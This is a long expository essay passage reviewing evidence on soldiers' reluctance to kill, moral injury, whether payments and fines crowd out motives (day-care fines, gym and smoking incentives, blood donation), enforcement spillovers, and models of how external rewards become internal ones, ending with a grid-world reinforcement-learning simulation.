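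Grossman's better reply is that other evidence supports the same conclusion. In a Prussian test in the late 1700s, a battalion firing from 75 yards hit a 100-foot-long target with 60% of its shots. Yet the historian Paddy Griffith estimated that a regiment in a Napoleonic or Civil War battle, firing at an exposed enemy about 30 yards away, usually hit only one or two men a minute. About 12,000 of the 27,574 muskets salvaged after the battle of Gettysburg contained more than one load, and one contained 23. Grossman thinks many of the men who loaded them were only pretending to fire.

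Some soldiers who reloaded muskets they hadn't fired may have been avoiding killing, but a frightened man in a noisy firing line might also not notice that his musket had failed to go off, and load it again. The men who shot at the Prussian target had a clear view without smoke and no reason to fear for their lives. The same problem affects a British study from 1986, in which soldiers fighting mock battles with harmless lasers were much deadlier than units in real battles of the past. The researchers attributed the difference mainly to unwillingness to take part, but that unwillingness could come from fear of dying rather than reluctance to kill.

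### Reasons for not firing

Engen (2011), in *S.L.A. Marshall and the Ratio of Fire*, points out that Marshall seldom, if ever, interviewed the same company more than once. So even if only 20 men in a company of 100 fired in a given fight, as Marshall claimed, he couldn't have known whether the same 20 fired every time. If a different 20 fired in each fight, every man might have fired within five fights, and there would be no large group of men who were unable to kill.

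Soldiers also hold their fire for many ordinary reasons. They may be exhausted, have no target, have orders to wait, or hope that the enemy will leave them alone if they don't shoot. Harold Leinbaugh, who commanded a rifle company in Germany, told American Heritage that a standard divisional attack sent forward about 1,500 of some 13,000 men, so most of the division had no occasion to fire.

Engen considers fire discipline particularly important. Canadian manuals taught riflemen to hold their fire until it would do the most damage, because shooting early revealed their position and wasted ammunition. In questionnaires about their recent fighting, Canadian infantry officers criticized excessive shooting, and none mentioned men who would not fight. British and Canadian weapons specialists who studied more than 100 rifle companies in northwest Europe, questioning privates as well as officers,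 do not seem to have come across the problem either.

This evidence is indirect, since nobody had asked those officers to count the men who fired. Engen also acknowledges that a few reports from the time, mostly American, described men not firing as a problem. The American and Canadian armies may have differed, but they fought the same enemy in the same places with similar equipment, and a universal human resistance to killing should have affected Canadians as well. It is hard to believe that four in five Canadian riflemen failed to fire without their officers noticing.

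### Whether training raised the rate

If Marshall's figure for the Second World War is a guess, nobody knows how much firing increased afterwards. His figure for Korea has the same weakness. Some of his Korean evidence also concerned men defending a perimeter at night, who may have had more reason to shoot than men advancing across a field.

According to Chambers's summary of a 2002 article by the historian Kelly Jordan, Jordan accepts that soldiers in Korea fired more but attributes the increase to smaller squads and more automatic weapons rather than training. This explanation fits Marshall's observation that men with machine guns nearly always fired. If a squad loses some of its riflemen and gains an automatic weapon, a larger share of its men will fire, even if none of them feels differently about killing.

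The dates also fit Grossman's account poorly. The Army developed its pop-up target range in the mid-1950s, in a program called Trainfire, so the range can't explain what soldiers did in Korea between 1950 and 1953. Its designers wanted soldiers to get better at spotting and hitting targets that didn't look like a bull's-eye. When they compared the new course with the old one, they tested those skills, not soldiers' willingness to shoot a person.

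The evidence for Vietnam is better because it doesn't come from Marshall. In *Reading Athena's Dance Card*, Glenn surveyed veterans of the 1st Cavalry Division and found that nearly all American soldiers engaged the enemy when they had to. According to HistoryNet, only nine of the veterans said they had never personally fired. Some may have been reluctant to admit it, but the main problem is the lack of a comparable survey of riflemen from 1944. Vietnam veterans had trained on pop-up targets, but they also carried automatic rifles and often fought at close range in ambushes, which may also explain why so many fired.

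Grossman also mentions the Falklands War of 1982. British soldiers told the historian Richard Holmes that they had seen none of their own men fail to fire, but had seen Argentine soldiers, whose training was more old-fashioned, fail to do so. Many of those Argentines were cold, poorly led conscripts, which may also explain why they didn't fire, and the reports about them came from the soldiers who had just defeated them.

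Grossman concedes that killing may not have increased along with firing, since soldiers often shoot to frighten the enemy or to feel less frightened themselves. This matters because a soldier who fires over everyone's head can satisfy his sergeant without breaking the norm against killing.

Grossman also applied the theory to civilians. According to the NCJRS summary of his book, he argues that films and interactive video games condition American children to kill in much the same way as the army conditions soldiers. He considered soldiers less dangerous because they also learn to fire only on orders. But arrests of young Americans for violent crimes fell by more than half in the two decades after the mid-1990s, while shooting games became far more popular and realistic. Many other things affect crime, so games could still have a small effect, but conditioning as powerful as Grossman describes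 should have been easier to see.

### An aversion to pretend harm

People may still have a strong aversion to killing, even if Marshall's figures can't show it. In 2012, Fiery Cushman and colleagues asked volunteers to carry out several acts of pretend violence that they knew would hurt nobody, such as firing a fake gun at the experimenter's face and striking a realistic baby doll against a table. Other volunteers watched someone else do these things, or made similar but nonviolent movements, such as hitting a nail with a hammer.

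The researchers measured how much the volunteers' blood vessels tightened, which is part of the body's reaction to a threat. The vessels tightened most in the people who carried out the pretend violence themselves. Concern for a victim can't easily explain this, because there was no victim, and those who watched saw the same acts but reacted less. Cushman and his colleagues concluded that people are averse to the act itself, apart from its effect on anyone.

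Mowrer's theory would predict this reaction in people whom adults had scolded for hitting as children, but an inborn aversion would produce the same result. Either way, the aversion was weak enough that the volunteers went ahead when an experimenter politely asked them to. They were civilians, and nobody knows whether soldiers trained to shoot at human silhouettes would react less.

### What killing does to those who have done it

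Grossman interviewed a man who had been a sergeant at Bastogne in 1944. The sergeant spoke freely about comrades who had died. When Grossman asked about the men he had killed, he said that you usually couldn't be sure who had done it. Then he began to describe the one time he had been sure, and broke down. He had trained before pop-up targets existed, so conditioning can't have caused his distress.

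Researchers have tried to find out how common such distress is by comparing veterans who killed with veterans who did not. Those who killed have usually also been in more danger and seen more people die, so a study has to separate the effects of killing from those of combat in general. *Current perspectives on the mental health of UK military personnel and veterans* describes a British study in which the odds of probable post-traumatic stress disorder (PTSD) were 2.7 times as high among personnel who reported a lot of combat as among those who reported little.

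A 2010 study by Shira Maguen and colleagues surveyed 2,797 American soldiers who had just returned from Iraq, 40% of whom said they had killed someone or had reason to believe their actions had caused a death. *Disarming Ex-Combatants' Minds* explains that the soldiers also reported whether they had been wounded, seen dead bodies or watched someone being killed. After accounting for these experiences, Maguen's team found that soldiers who had killed still had more symptoms of PTSD, more anger, and more problems with alcohol and relationships.

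Three yes-or-no questions are a crude measure of combat. A soldier who saw one death would give the same answer as a soldier who saw one every week for a year, but the second is more likely to have killed. Some of the apparent effect of killing may therefore come from heavier fighting. The question about killing was also crude, because it did not distinguish a man who shot an armed enemy from one who called in artillery and later learned that a family had died.

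Maguen's team found a similar pattern among Vietnam veterans, using more detailed questions about combat. In a 2012 analysis, veterans with more experience of killing had about twice the odds of having had suicidal thoughts, even after the team accounted for combat, PTSD, depression and drug and alcohol problems. But the estimate was imprecise, and the true figure could plausibly have been anywhere from 1.07 to 3.67.

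The concept of PTSD is mainly about responses to danger, but many veterans describe something closer to guilt. In the 1990s, the psychiatrist Jonathan Shay used the term "moral injury", mostly for what soldiers suffer when their commanders betray what is right. In 2009, Brett Litz and colleagues widened the term to cover the lasting harm people may suffer after doing, failing to prevent or witnessing something that violates their deepest moral beliefs.

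Killing is only one possible cause of moral injury, and apparently not the most common. In a 2017 study of 564 American combat veterans by Blair Wisco and colleagues, about 11% said they had violated their own moral code, about a quarter said others had done things they thought wrong, and about a quarter felt betrayed. In 2018, Victoria Williamson and colleagues combined 13 studies of various occupations and found that such experiences accounted for about 9% of the variation in PTSD symptoms and 2% of the variation in suicidal thoughts and behavior.

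More recent work has tried to distinguish distressing memories from an injury that disrupts someone's life. In a national survey that Maguen and colleagues published in 2025, about half of combat veterans had experienced something that could cause moral injury, but only around 6 or 7% seemed to have an injury serious enough to need attention. The rate was similar among health care workers, so moral injury evidently also affects people who have not killed. Moral injury is still not a psychiatric diagnosis, although in 2025 the American Psychiatric Association added moral problems to a category in its manual that had covered only religious and spiritual problems.

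### Erased, overridden or never broken

There are at least three ways to understand what happens to the norm against killing. Training may erase it, so that the soldier no longer minds killing. Training may instead override it in situations like those he trained for, and he feels guilty afterwards. Or he may never have broken it. Most people who teach their children that killing is wrong also take them to war memorials, so the rule he learned as a child may already have made an exception for war.

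| | Erased | Overridden | War always an exception |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Reaction to pretend harm after training | Weaker everywhere | Weaker only in settings like the training | No change |
| Distress after killing an armed enemy | No more than in others with the same combat experience | More | No more, unless he doubts it was right |
| Distress after killing a civilian | Little | A lot | A lot |
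| Violence at home | More | No change | No change |

The idea that military training erases the prohibition on killing has the least support. The distress of veterans who killed counts against it, unless heavier combat explains all of that distress. However, some evidence links combat roles to violence after soldiers return home. In 2013, Deirdre MacManus and colleagues matched the records of nearly 14,000 British military personnel with police data. Among men who had been to Iraq or Afghanistan, 6.3% of those in combat roles had later committed a violent offense, compared with 2.4% of those in other roles. After the researchers accounted for differences such as earlier offending, the combat group's risk was about one and a half times as high. Trauma and drinking could explain this difference as well as a weaker prohibition could, and about 94% of the men in combat roles had no such offense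 on record.

The other two readings are harder to decide between. The distress of men who killed seems to favor the view that training overrides the norm, but a man can feel guilty without thinking he did wrong. In self-determination theory, such guilt would be a sign of introjection. A veteran who believes he was right to shoot and still dreams about it may have both a norm he accepts, which allows killing in war, and an older aversion to killing that persists even in war.

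In 2013, Maguen and colleagues examined whom 227 veterans of Iraq and Afghanistan had killed, if anyone, and why. The odds of being in the group with the worst PTSD symptoms were four to five times as high for veterans who had killed a noncombatant, or had killed out of anger or revenge, as for those who had not killed. For all veterans who had killed, the odds were about twice as high. This is roughly what one would expect if soldiers distinguish killing that the norm allows in war from killing that it doesn't. It also fits Wisco's finding that only about one combat veteran in nine reported violating their own moral code, even though 40% of Maguen's Iraq veterans thought they had caused a death. However, these were different groups of veterans, and the groups in the 2013 study were small.

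On this evidence, most soldiers probably keep the norm against killing, with its exception for war, and many also have an aversion to killing that the exception doesn't remove. Conditioning may help some of them shoot sooner, but nobody has shown that they need it.

An army could test part of this at little expense by randomly assigning recruits to practice on man-shaped or plain targets, giving both groups the same number of shots, and measuring their reactions to Cushman's pretend violence before and after. It could also ask all the recruits beforehand when they think killing is wrong. Researchers can't randomly assign who will later kill, so they would still have to compare soldiers who had been in the same firefights, and ask those who had killed whether the dead person was armed and whether they would do it again.

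## What remains when payments and fines stop, 2000 to now

Most laboratory experiments on rewards last an hour or two and use tasks such as puzzles. Around 2000, economists began to test payments and fines in day-care centers, gyms, schools and blood drives, where people had their own time, money and comfort at stake. Some economists kept measuring behavior after the incentive ended, often using records such as gym card swipes instead of self-reports.

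Economists call it crowding out when an incentive weakens the motives people already had. People may do less of something while they are paid for it, or less than they originally did once the payment stops. A large payment can hide crowding out for as long as it lasts, so comparing people's conduct before and after the incentive is a better way to find out whether a norm has survived.

### A fine for late parents

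In *A Fine is a Price*, Gneezy and Rustichini (2000) counted late pick-ups at ten private day-care centers in Haifa, Israel, for 20 weeks. The centers closed at four in the afternoon, and when parents came late, a teacher had to wait with their children. The contract gave the closing time but set no penalty for lateness. After four weeks, six centers chosen at random posted notice of a fine of 10 shekels per child, then about $2.70, for coming more than ten minutes late. These centers added the fines to the monthly bill, and the money went to the owner, not the teacher. Twelve weeks after introducing the fine, they cancelled it without explanation.

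| Late pick-ups per center per week | Weeks 1–4 | Weeks 5–16 | Weeks 17–20 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Six centers that fined parents in weeks 5–16 | 8.0 | 16.4 | 18.7 |
| Four centers that never did | 10.0 | 9.2 | 8.3 |

Late pick-ups increased for a few weeks after the fine began, settled at about twice their old level, and stayed there after the fine ended. Each center had about 34 children, and late pick-ups rose from roughly 5% of all pick-ups to 11%. Most parents still came on time on most days.

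Ten centers is a small sample, and the fine did not have the same effect everywhere. In a draft with the same title, Gneezy and Rustichini (1998) listed a seventh center with the fine, where parents were late five or six times a week throughout. The published tables leave it out, and the paper mentions incomplete records at two centers, while the draft mentioned only one. Including the seventh center gives averages of 7.8, 14.9 and 16.8, so the main result doesn't depend on leaving it out.

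### A price, or news about the penalty

The paper's title refers to one explanation. Before the fine, parents may have thought the teacher who waited was doing them a favor, and felt they shouldn't take advantage of her. The fine turned her waiting into a service they could buy without guilt, and fairly cheaply, since babysitters charged 15 to 20 shekels an hour.

This explains why lateness rose, but not why it stayed high after the fine ended, when the teacher was doing parents a favor again. Gneezy and Rustichini suggest that parents had come to follow another rule, "Once a commodity, always a commodity." They admit that needing three norms to explain three facts looks awkward.

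Their other explanation doesn't involve norms. At first, parents didn't know what the manager would do to someone who was often late. She might have told them to find another day-care center. When she announced a small fine, they learned that she was not so strict. They tested her for a few weeks, found that nothing worse happened, and came late more often. Cancelling the fine didn't make them forget what they had learned. On this account, many parents had only been complying out of caution, so the fine did not destroy a sense of duty.

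Lateness could also have been self-sustaining. A teacher already waiting for one child loses little by waiting for a second, so a parent who expects others to be late has less reason to hurry.

Gneezy and Rustichini concluded that they could not settle the question from their data. The information-based explanation accounts more simply for the last four weeks, but four weeks is not long for a sense of duty to recover. Managers also told any parent who asked that the fine had been a trial and that its results were being evaluated, so some parents may have expected the fine to return.

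Kornhauser, Lu and Tontrup (2019), in *Testing a Fine is a Price in the Lab*, looked for the price effect more directly. They paid people in advance for work. Anyone who didn't do it kept the money but left a partner with extra work. Some faced no penalty for this, while others had to pay the partner a fine. On average, the fine made no difference. But people who had shown more concern for others on a separate measure did less of the work when there was a fine, and more selfish people did more. When the fine went to the experimenter instead, the considerate people kept to the contract more often, presumably because they could no longer feel that they had paid their partner for the extra work.

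This is good evidence that some people treat a fine as a price, although a difference between subgroups needs to be replicated before anyone relies on it. It is also unclear which version the day-care centers resemble, because the parents' money went to the business they had let down but not to the teacher who stayed late.

Fining parents who pick up their children late can reduce lateness. Deschamps and Pénin (2014), in *La construction d'une sanction*, studied Asnières-sur-Seine, a town near Paris that began fining parents at its 32 after-school centers in January 2013. Late pick-ups fell from about 159 a month to 96. Parents had helped to design the scheme, and the town justified it by explaining the trouble that lateness caused staff. The fine rose with the length of the delay and the family's income, and the town could exclude the child as a last resort.

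Either explanation of the Haifa result could also explain the French one. Parents there could not conclude that a small fine was the worst that could happen, and the town kept telling them that lateness was wrong, which makes a fine feel less like a price. Because the town did all this at once, without a comparison group, nobody can tell which part mattered. The fine was also still in force when Deschamps and Pénin counted, so their figures can't show whether parents would stay punctual without it.

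### Paying people to go to the gym

Gneezy also helped produce the best-known evidence against crowding out. In *Incentives to Exercise*, Charness and Gneezy (2009) paid university students to use the campus gym, then tracked their visits after the payments ended. If payment crowds out the wish to exercise, students should have gone less often than they did before being paid.

In Chicago, the researchers paid some students $25 to go to the gym once in a week, and some of these another $100 to go eight more times over the next month. In San Diego, all the students got $175 for attending three meetings, but some also had to visit the gym once, and others eight times. The table shows the average number of visits per week before the incentive and after it ended. The later period lasted seven weeks in Chicago and 13 in San Diego.

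| Visits required | Chicago, before | Chicago, after | San Diego, before | San Diego, after |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 0.59 | 0.56 | 0.81 | 1.10 |
| One | 0.70 | 0.76 | 0.62 | 0.87 |
| Eight | 0.60 | 1.24 | 0.52 | 1.46 |

The whole gain came from students who had not been going every week. In San Diego, 26 of 49 such students became regulars after the month of required visits. Students who were already regulars showed no gain. In San Diego they went slightly less often than before, while regulars in the other groups went more. This drop might be crowding out, but it involved only 11 students. Someone who never goes to the gym can't go less, so the experiments could hardly have detected crowding out in the students who produced the gain.

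Acland and Levy (2014), in *Naiveté, Projection Bias, and Habit Formation in Gym Attendance*, repeated the experiment at Berkeley with 120 people who said they didn't exercise regularly at a gym. In the two months after the payments ended, the paid group made 0.19 more visits a week than the comparison group, less than a third of the effect in Chicago, though both estimates are rough. After a four-week winter break, there was no reliable difference between the groups. Charness and Gneezy had found such a slow decline in San Diego that they calculated the gain would take 120 weeks to wear off, but their records ended with the school year.

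Larger trials have also found that little of the effect lasts after a program ends. In *Megastudies improve the impact of applied behavioral science* (2021), Katherine Milkman and colleagues tested dozens of four-week programs on members of an American gym chain. Of these, 45% increased visits while they ran, but only 8% had a measurable effect afterwards. In *Incentives, Commitments, and Habit Formation in Exercise*, Royer, Stehr and Sydnor found that four weeks of payments for gym visits at a large company had only small lasting effects. The most durable change came when employees could also stake their own money on continuing to go, and it was still detectable several years later.

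### Eating vegetables and giving up smoking

Children's eating habits lasted somewhat better. In 2016, George Loewenstein, Joseph Price and Kevin Volpp reported on about 8,000 children at 40 elementary schools who got a small reward for eating a serving of fruit or vegetables at lunch. The share of children who did so doubled from 39%. Two months after the rewards ended, the share was still 21% higher than before the rewards began in schools that had given them for three weeks, and 44% higher in schools that had given them for five. This suggests that longer practice helps the habit last.

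In a 2009 study, Volpp and colleagues offered half of 878 smokers at a large American company up to $750 to quit. When the payments ended, 14.7% of those offered money had quit, compared with 5.0% of the others. Six months later the figures were 9.4% and 3.6%, so about three fifths of the difference remained.

*Personal financial incentives for changing habitual health-related behaviors* (Mantzari, Vogt and colleagues, 2015) combined 34 trials with 10,585 adults. Two to three months after the payments stopped, people who had been eligible for them still had about twice the odds of meeting their targets. There was no reliable effect beyond three months. Most of the lasting benefit was in smoking, while improvements in weight and similar measures did not persist. *Enhancing Weight Loss Programs*, a 2026 meta-analysis, also found no effect on weight after the incentives ended.

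Few trials ran long enough to give precise answers, so researchers could have missed a modest lasting effect. For smoking, at least, the effect of incentives probably lasts beyond the three-month limit. In 2019, Caitlin Notley and colleagues reviewed 33 trials and found that people offered incentives were about one and a half times as likely as others to have quit after six months or more. The benefit was similar when the reviewers left out trials that were still paying participants at that point.

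### Habit or a changed value

People who keep exercising after the payments stop pass the most direct test of internalization, but none of these studies shows that they came to value anything new. They may just have formed a habit.

Economists call an activity habit-forming if doing more of it now makes people want to do more of it later, whatever the reason. Psychologists usually define a habit more narrowly, as a response that a familiar cue triggers without much thought. A student who has gone to the gym after every Tuesday lecture for a month may walk there on the fifth Tuesday without deciding to. If the lecture moves to another building, she may stop going.

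The winter break at Berkeley removed most such cues, and the effect of the payments largely disappeared. Acland and Levy also consider whether the original gain might have come from people discovering that exercise was better than they expected, or making friends at the gym. But knowledge and friendships should usually survive a month's holiday, and so should a belief that one ought to exercise.

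Most of the participants probably already believed that fitness is important. Before the month of payments, they predicted that they would go to the gym at least twice as often as they later did. Only agreement that "fitness is important" reliably predicted a large increase in someone's visits. The money seems to have helped people act on a value they already had, which is useful but isn't internalization.

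Smoking is a different case because quitting is hardest in the first weeks, during nicotine withdrawal. If a payment helps someone through those weeks, not smoking then becomes easier, whether or not his view of smoking has changed. Children may similarly come to like carrots by eating them, without deciding that they should.

A month may also be too short to form a habit. In 2010, Phillippa Lally and colleagues estimated that people needed between 18 and 254 days for a new daily behavior to become automatic. *Reduction of Financial Health Incentives and Changes in Physical Activity* (2023) examined an app that cut its rewards for walking by 90% after more than a year. Over the next eight weeks, users' daily steps fell by only about 100 to 300, after an earlier gain of around 900. Habit is a plausible reason, but some users may have kept walking for the remaining 10% of the rewards.

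Researchers can separate habit from conviction by studying people who move. In 2005, the psychologist Wendy Wood and colleagues followed students who transferred to another university. Their habits of exercising, reading the newspaper and watching television tended to survive if the new surroundings resembled the old ones. When the surroundings differed, the students' behavior depended more on their intentions. Payment trials could use the same method. If a woman moves to a new city and looks for a gym because she thinks she should exercise, she is acting on more than habit.

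### Paying for blood

People go to the gym mostly out of self-interest, but many think of giving blood as a duty to others. The British social researcher Richard Titmuss argued in *The Gift Relationship* (1970) that paying donors reduces the amount and quality of blood. He compared Britain, where donors were unpaid, with the United States, where many sold their blood, and thought that a market drove out the wish to give. His comparison could not separate the effect of payment from that of the many other differences between the two countries.

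Early studies of students gave him some support. Deschamps and Pénin recount that research in 1973 found that moderate payments reduced the amount of blood offered, while larger ones increased it. Similarly, when Gneezy and Rustichini had students answer 50 questions from an IQ test, those paid a tenth of a shekel for each correct answer did worse than those offered nothing extra.

Whether people expect a small payment to reduce help may depend on whether they compare it with other offers. In *Rewarding More Is Better for Soliciting Help, Yet More So for Cash*, Imada, Chan and colleagues (2022) asked how likely the average person would be to help a stranger load a sofa into a van. When each American participant saw only one offer, those who read about a 50-cent payment gave ratings about 2.5 points lower, on an 11-point scale, than those who read nothing about money. British participants,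 who judged all the offers, expected slightly more help for the small payment than for none. Perhaps 50 cents seems insulting alone but better than nothing in a list. Both results are predictions about other people's behavior rather than measurements of actual help.

In 2008, Carl Mellström and Magnus Johannesson invited 262 Swedish students to take the health examination required of new blood donors. Among women, 52% agreed without payment, 30% when offered 50 kronor (about seven dollars), and 53% when they could give the money to charity. Payment made no clear difference among men. The women's results match what Titmuss would have predicted, but the groups were small.

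Larger trials have mostly contradicted the idea that rewards reduce blood donation. In a Swiss experiment published in 2020, with more than 10,000 previous donors, Lorenz Goette and Alois Stutzer found that a free lottery ticket increased donations, especially among people who had given less often. A free cholesterol test made no difference. A 2013 meta-analysis by Claudia Niza and colleagues, which covered only seven studies, found no clear effect of incentives in either direction.

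In the most relevant trial, reported in 2014, Nicola Lacetera, Mario Macis and Robert Slonim tracked what past blood donors did after the American Red Cross offered them gift cards worth $5, $10 or $15 to give again. The offers increased donations, and larger cards drew more donors, though some of these people had only changed where or when they gave. The offers had no long-term effects, so they neither destroyed the motive to donate nor created a lasting habit. People can give whole blood only every couple of months, which leaves little chance to form a habit.

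Thank-you gifts may still put some people off donating while they are on offer. In 2017, Matthew Chao found that a public radio station received fewer donations when its letters offered thank-you gifts. In an online experiment, a gift reduced donations if it was prominent on the screen but not if it was inconspicuous. Chao thought the gift drew attention away from the cause. FORRT's *Demotivating incentives and motivation crowding out in charitable giving* lists one replication, by Holzmeister and colleagues in 2024, and records it as successful.

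Holzmeister's team repeated online experiments, so its result does not confirm what happened at the radio station. The result also covers only donations made while the gift was available. If Chao is right about attention, people should give as before once the gift is out of sight, because they cared about the cause all along.

### Whether enforcement carries over

Fines and payments usually apply to one act. A broader question is whether people who live under well-enforced rules also behave better where nobody enforces anything. Crowding out would make them behave worse, because they would come to rely on the penalty. But people who cooperate every day because it benefits them may also keep cooperating out of habit in situations where they gain nothing from it.

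In 2016, Alexander Peysakhovich and David Rand tested in a laboratory whether people keep cooperating after the incentive to do so ends. Participants played games in which each could give up some money so that their partner gained a larger amount. In one group, every game had a seven in eight chance of continuing for another round, so selfish players risked losing their partner's help later. In the other group, the chance was one in eight, so selfishness carried little risk. Everyone then played the same anonymous, one-off games. Players from the first group were more generous and trusting, and more willing to punish selfishness, even though they could gain nothing by it. The difference was greatest among people who tended to rely on intuition, which is why Peysakhovich and Rand attribute it to habit.

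Because people were assigned to the two groups at random, the earlier games must have caused the difference. The new games differed from the old ones, so people weren't just repeating the same response to the same cue. But they played both in the same session, so the experiment can't show whether anyone remained more generous after leaving. The pressure to cooperate also came from partners rather than an authority.

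In a 2017 follow-up, Michael Stagnaro, Antonio Arechar and Rand had people play a group game in which a central institution punished those who contributed little. People who had played under stronger enforcement later gave more money to a stranger, but were no more willing to punish selfishness. In 2021, Florian Engl, Arno Riedl and Roberto Weber had groups play two identical games and enforced cooperation in only one. Cooperation also rose in the unenforced game, by as much as 30 to 40% of the rise in the enforced one. People also became more optimistic about how others would behave, so part of the carry-over may come from a norm of cooperating if others do.

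That could help explain why the fine in Haifa had the opposite effect. People in these games saw others cooperate because enforcement worked, but the fine didn't stop parents from coming late, and those who did saw others doing the same.

Outside the laboratory, researchers have looked for people who carry habits from one system of enforcement to another. A 2007 study by Raymond Fisman and Edward Miguel examined United Nations diplomats in New York, whose diplomatic immunity let them ignore parking fines until late 2002. Kuwait's diplomats collected about 250 unpaid tickets each per year, while those from Norway, Sweden and Britain had none. Diplomats from more corrupt countries tended to have more unpaid tickets, and these differences persisted. When the city began taking diplomatic plates away from cars with several unpaid tickets, violations fell by about 98%.

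The diplomats all faced the same streets and the same absence of penalties, so something other than New York's enforcement made the Norwegians park legally. It may have been a norm they had internalized at home, or an ambassador who disliked bad publicity. The study also can't show that enforcement in Norway produced such a norm. Honest people may be easier to govern, in which case the norm came before the enforcement.

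Simon Gächter, who also worked on the traffic-light experiment, and Jonathan Schulz tried to reduce that second problem in 2016. They had 2,568 young people in 23 countries roll a die in private, and paid them according to the number they reported. Nobody could catch an individual liar, but the researchers could compare a group's average claim with the average expected by chance. People claimed more in countries with more corruption, tax evasion and electoral fraud. The data on those came from 2003, when most participants were children and could not have contributed to the wrongdoing.

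Outright lying was fairly rare even in the more corrupt countries. Participants rolled a die twice and were supposed to report only the first roll. The average claim would have been 2.5 units of money if everyone had been honest, about 3.5 if everyone had reported the better of the two rolls, and 5 if everyone had claimed the maximum. In many countries the average was close to or below 3.5, as if people were willing to bend the rule but not to invent a number.

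Participants' childhoods differed in many ways besides the enforcement of rules, so the correlation can't establish a cause. Not every study has found it, either. Also in 2016, Heather Mann and colleagues used another die-rolling task with students and people in coffee shops in five countries. Dishonesty was similar in all five and unrelated to ratings of corruption, although five countries are too few to rule out a connection. Abigail Barr and Danila Serra ran a bribery game with foreign students at Oxford and found that corruption in the students' home countries predicted who would offer or take bribes among undergraduates but not among graduate students. They got the same pattern when they repeated the experiment two years later.

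One historical comparison suggests the opposite. The Kuba Kingdom, founded in the seventeenth century in what is now the Democratic Republic of the Congo, had courts, juries, police and taxes, while neighboring villages had much weaker institutions. In 2017, Sara Lowes, Nathan Nunn, James Robinson and Jonathan Weigel compared people whose ancestors had lived just inside the kingdom with those whose ancestors had lived just outside it. The descendants of those inside were more likely to cheat for money in experiments, possibly because parents who could rely on the police and courts to keep their children honest made less effort to teach them honesty.

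## Models of how an outside reward becomes an inner one, the 2020s

Payment trials can show that a behavior outlasted the incentive, but they seldom show what changed in the person. Researchers have proposed several theories of that change. One is an older idea, which experimenters took up again in the 2020s, that people can come to like effort. Newer theories propose that children build a copy of their parents' approval and reward themselves with it, or that people have an inborn taste for approval and can satisfy it partly by imagining it.

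### Learning to like hard work

Most norms take some effort to follow. In *Learned Industriousness*, Eisenberger (1992) argued that rewards can make effort feel less unpleasant. Animals normally avoid effort. Rats, for example, press a lever only about as hard as they must to get food. But if food or praise regularly follows the feeling of working hard, that feeling should become somewhat rewarding through secondary reinforcement, the process that also makes a child work for a smile.

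Eisenberger assumed that effort feels similar whether someone is digging or doing sums, so rewarding hard work on one task should make people more willing to work hard at another. A girl whose parents praise her for working hard at the piano should give up less easily at arithmetic. The effect should spread further if she has earned rewards for many kinds of hard work, or if she thinks of both tasks as "schoolwork". By the same reasoning, a child who wins praise for easy work should come to prefer easy work.

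In 1967, Wenrich and colleagues fed some rats after every run down an alley and others only after every 15 runs. All the rats then learned to press a lever that gave food with every press. When the food stopped, the rats that had run 15 times for each reward pressed the lever more than the others did. But those rats had also learned to keep going through unrewarded runs. This is the partial reinforcement effect, and it need not involve any liking for effort.

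A 1979 experiment by Eisenberger and colleagues came closer to isolating effort. Some rats had to press a lever hard to get food, while others could press it lightly. Rats that need to press hard often press too gently, so they make more attempts for each reward. To equalize the number of presses, the researchers paired each rat that had to press hard with one that could press lightly, and made the second rat do extra presses to match the first one's failures. Both groups then went back to a runway where they had earlier run to and fro for food. The food was gone, but the rats that had pressed hard ran much more than the others.

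According to the theory, the liking for effort comes from past rewards, so it should fade if effort stops bringing any. A man whom nobody has praised for twenty years might then find the walk to the post office as tiresome as anyone else would. For most people, though, hard work still brings rewards somewhere, such as at a job or in a garden, and that could sustain the liking.

Clay, Mlynski and colleagues (2022), in *Rewarding cognitive effort increases the intrinsic value of mental labor*, tested whether people come to value mental effort itself after being rewarded for it. Participants first did memory tasks of varying difficulty, and some earned rewards that depended on their effort. All participants then chose the difficulty of a set of math problems, knowing they would get no more rewards. Those who had earned rewards for effort chose harder problems than a control group did.

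Someone who earns a reward for a right answer may just learn that they are good at the task. To avoid this, the researchers rewarded effort instead of correct answers in their laboratory experiment, estimating it from the activity of each person's heart and blood vessels (*The pleasure of effort*). A participant who tried hard and failed could still earn the reward. The experiment had 121 participants (TU Dresden, 2022). The team repeated the comparison in five online experiments with 1,457 people, and the combined results supported the laboratory finding.

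Other researchers have found weaker effects. In 2024, Hause Lin and colleagues reported only limited evidence that people rewarded for choosing hard tasks kept choosing them after the rewards ended, and mixed evidence that the preference carried over to an unrelated task.

These results seem to conflict with the finding that rewards tend to reduce interest, even when people earn them by doing well. Both may be true, because the experiments measured different things. Deci recorded whether people did a task at all, while Clay and colleagues recorded how hard a task people chose. A student might do fewer puzzles in her break after being paid for them, but still pick harder ones when she has to do some. People who were paid for trying hard may also have thought the experimenters admired effort, and kept trying to please them.

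Liking effort is also not the same as accepting a norm, since hard-working people can still break norms. In 1983, Eisenberger and Fred Masterson reported that students who had first been required to work on difficult problems later cheated less on an anagram test. But cheating is often just a way to avoid work, so students who mind work less have less reason to cheat. The theory may explain why some people find it easier to do what they think is right, but it doesn't explain how they come to think it is right.

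### A learner that rewards itself

Rong and Kleiman-Weiner (2024), in *Value Internalization*, proposed that while a parent is around, a child learns to predict which acts will win the parent's approval. When the parent is away, the child gets a reward from the prediction instead.

They tested this with a computer simulation that used reinforcement learning, in which a program tries out actions and gradually comes to prefer those that bring the most reward. The program tries to collect as much as possible of a quantity U:

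U = R_e + P × R_s + (1 − P) × R_i

R_e is the reward or penalty from the environment, such as the tiredness of walking. R_s is the social reward, a number representing the caregiver's praise or blame. R_i is the internal reward, the learner's estimate of what the caregiver would have given. P is 1 when the caregiver is present and 0 otherwise, so the learner gets R_e + R_s when P is 1 and R_e + R_i when P is 0.

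The learner moved around a five-by-five grid with a green goal square and three obstacles in random places. It could turn on the spot or move forward one square, and each move forward carried a penalty of 0.045. The caregiver gave it a reward of 0.4 for reaching the green square, which brought no other benefit. Each episode lasted 20 steps.

Suppose the goal is four moves away. With the caregiver present, going there is worth 0.4 − 4 × 0.045, or 0.22, ignoring a small discount for delay. If the caregiver has left and the learner has no internal reward, the trip is worth −0.18, so staying put is better. An accurate internal reward brings the trip's value back to 0.22.

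The simulated learners got steadily better at reaching the goal while the caregiver was present. After Rong and Kleiman-Weiner removed the caregiver at 6,000 episodes, the learner without an internal reward soon stopped going to the goal at all, while the learner with one kept reaching it as often as a learner whose caregiver had stayed.

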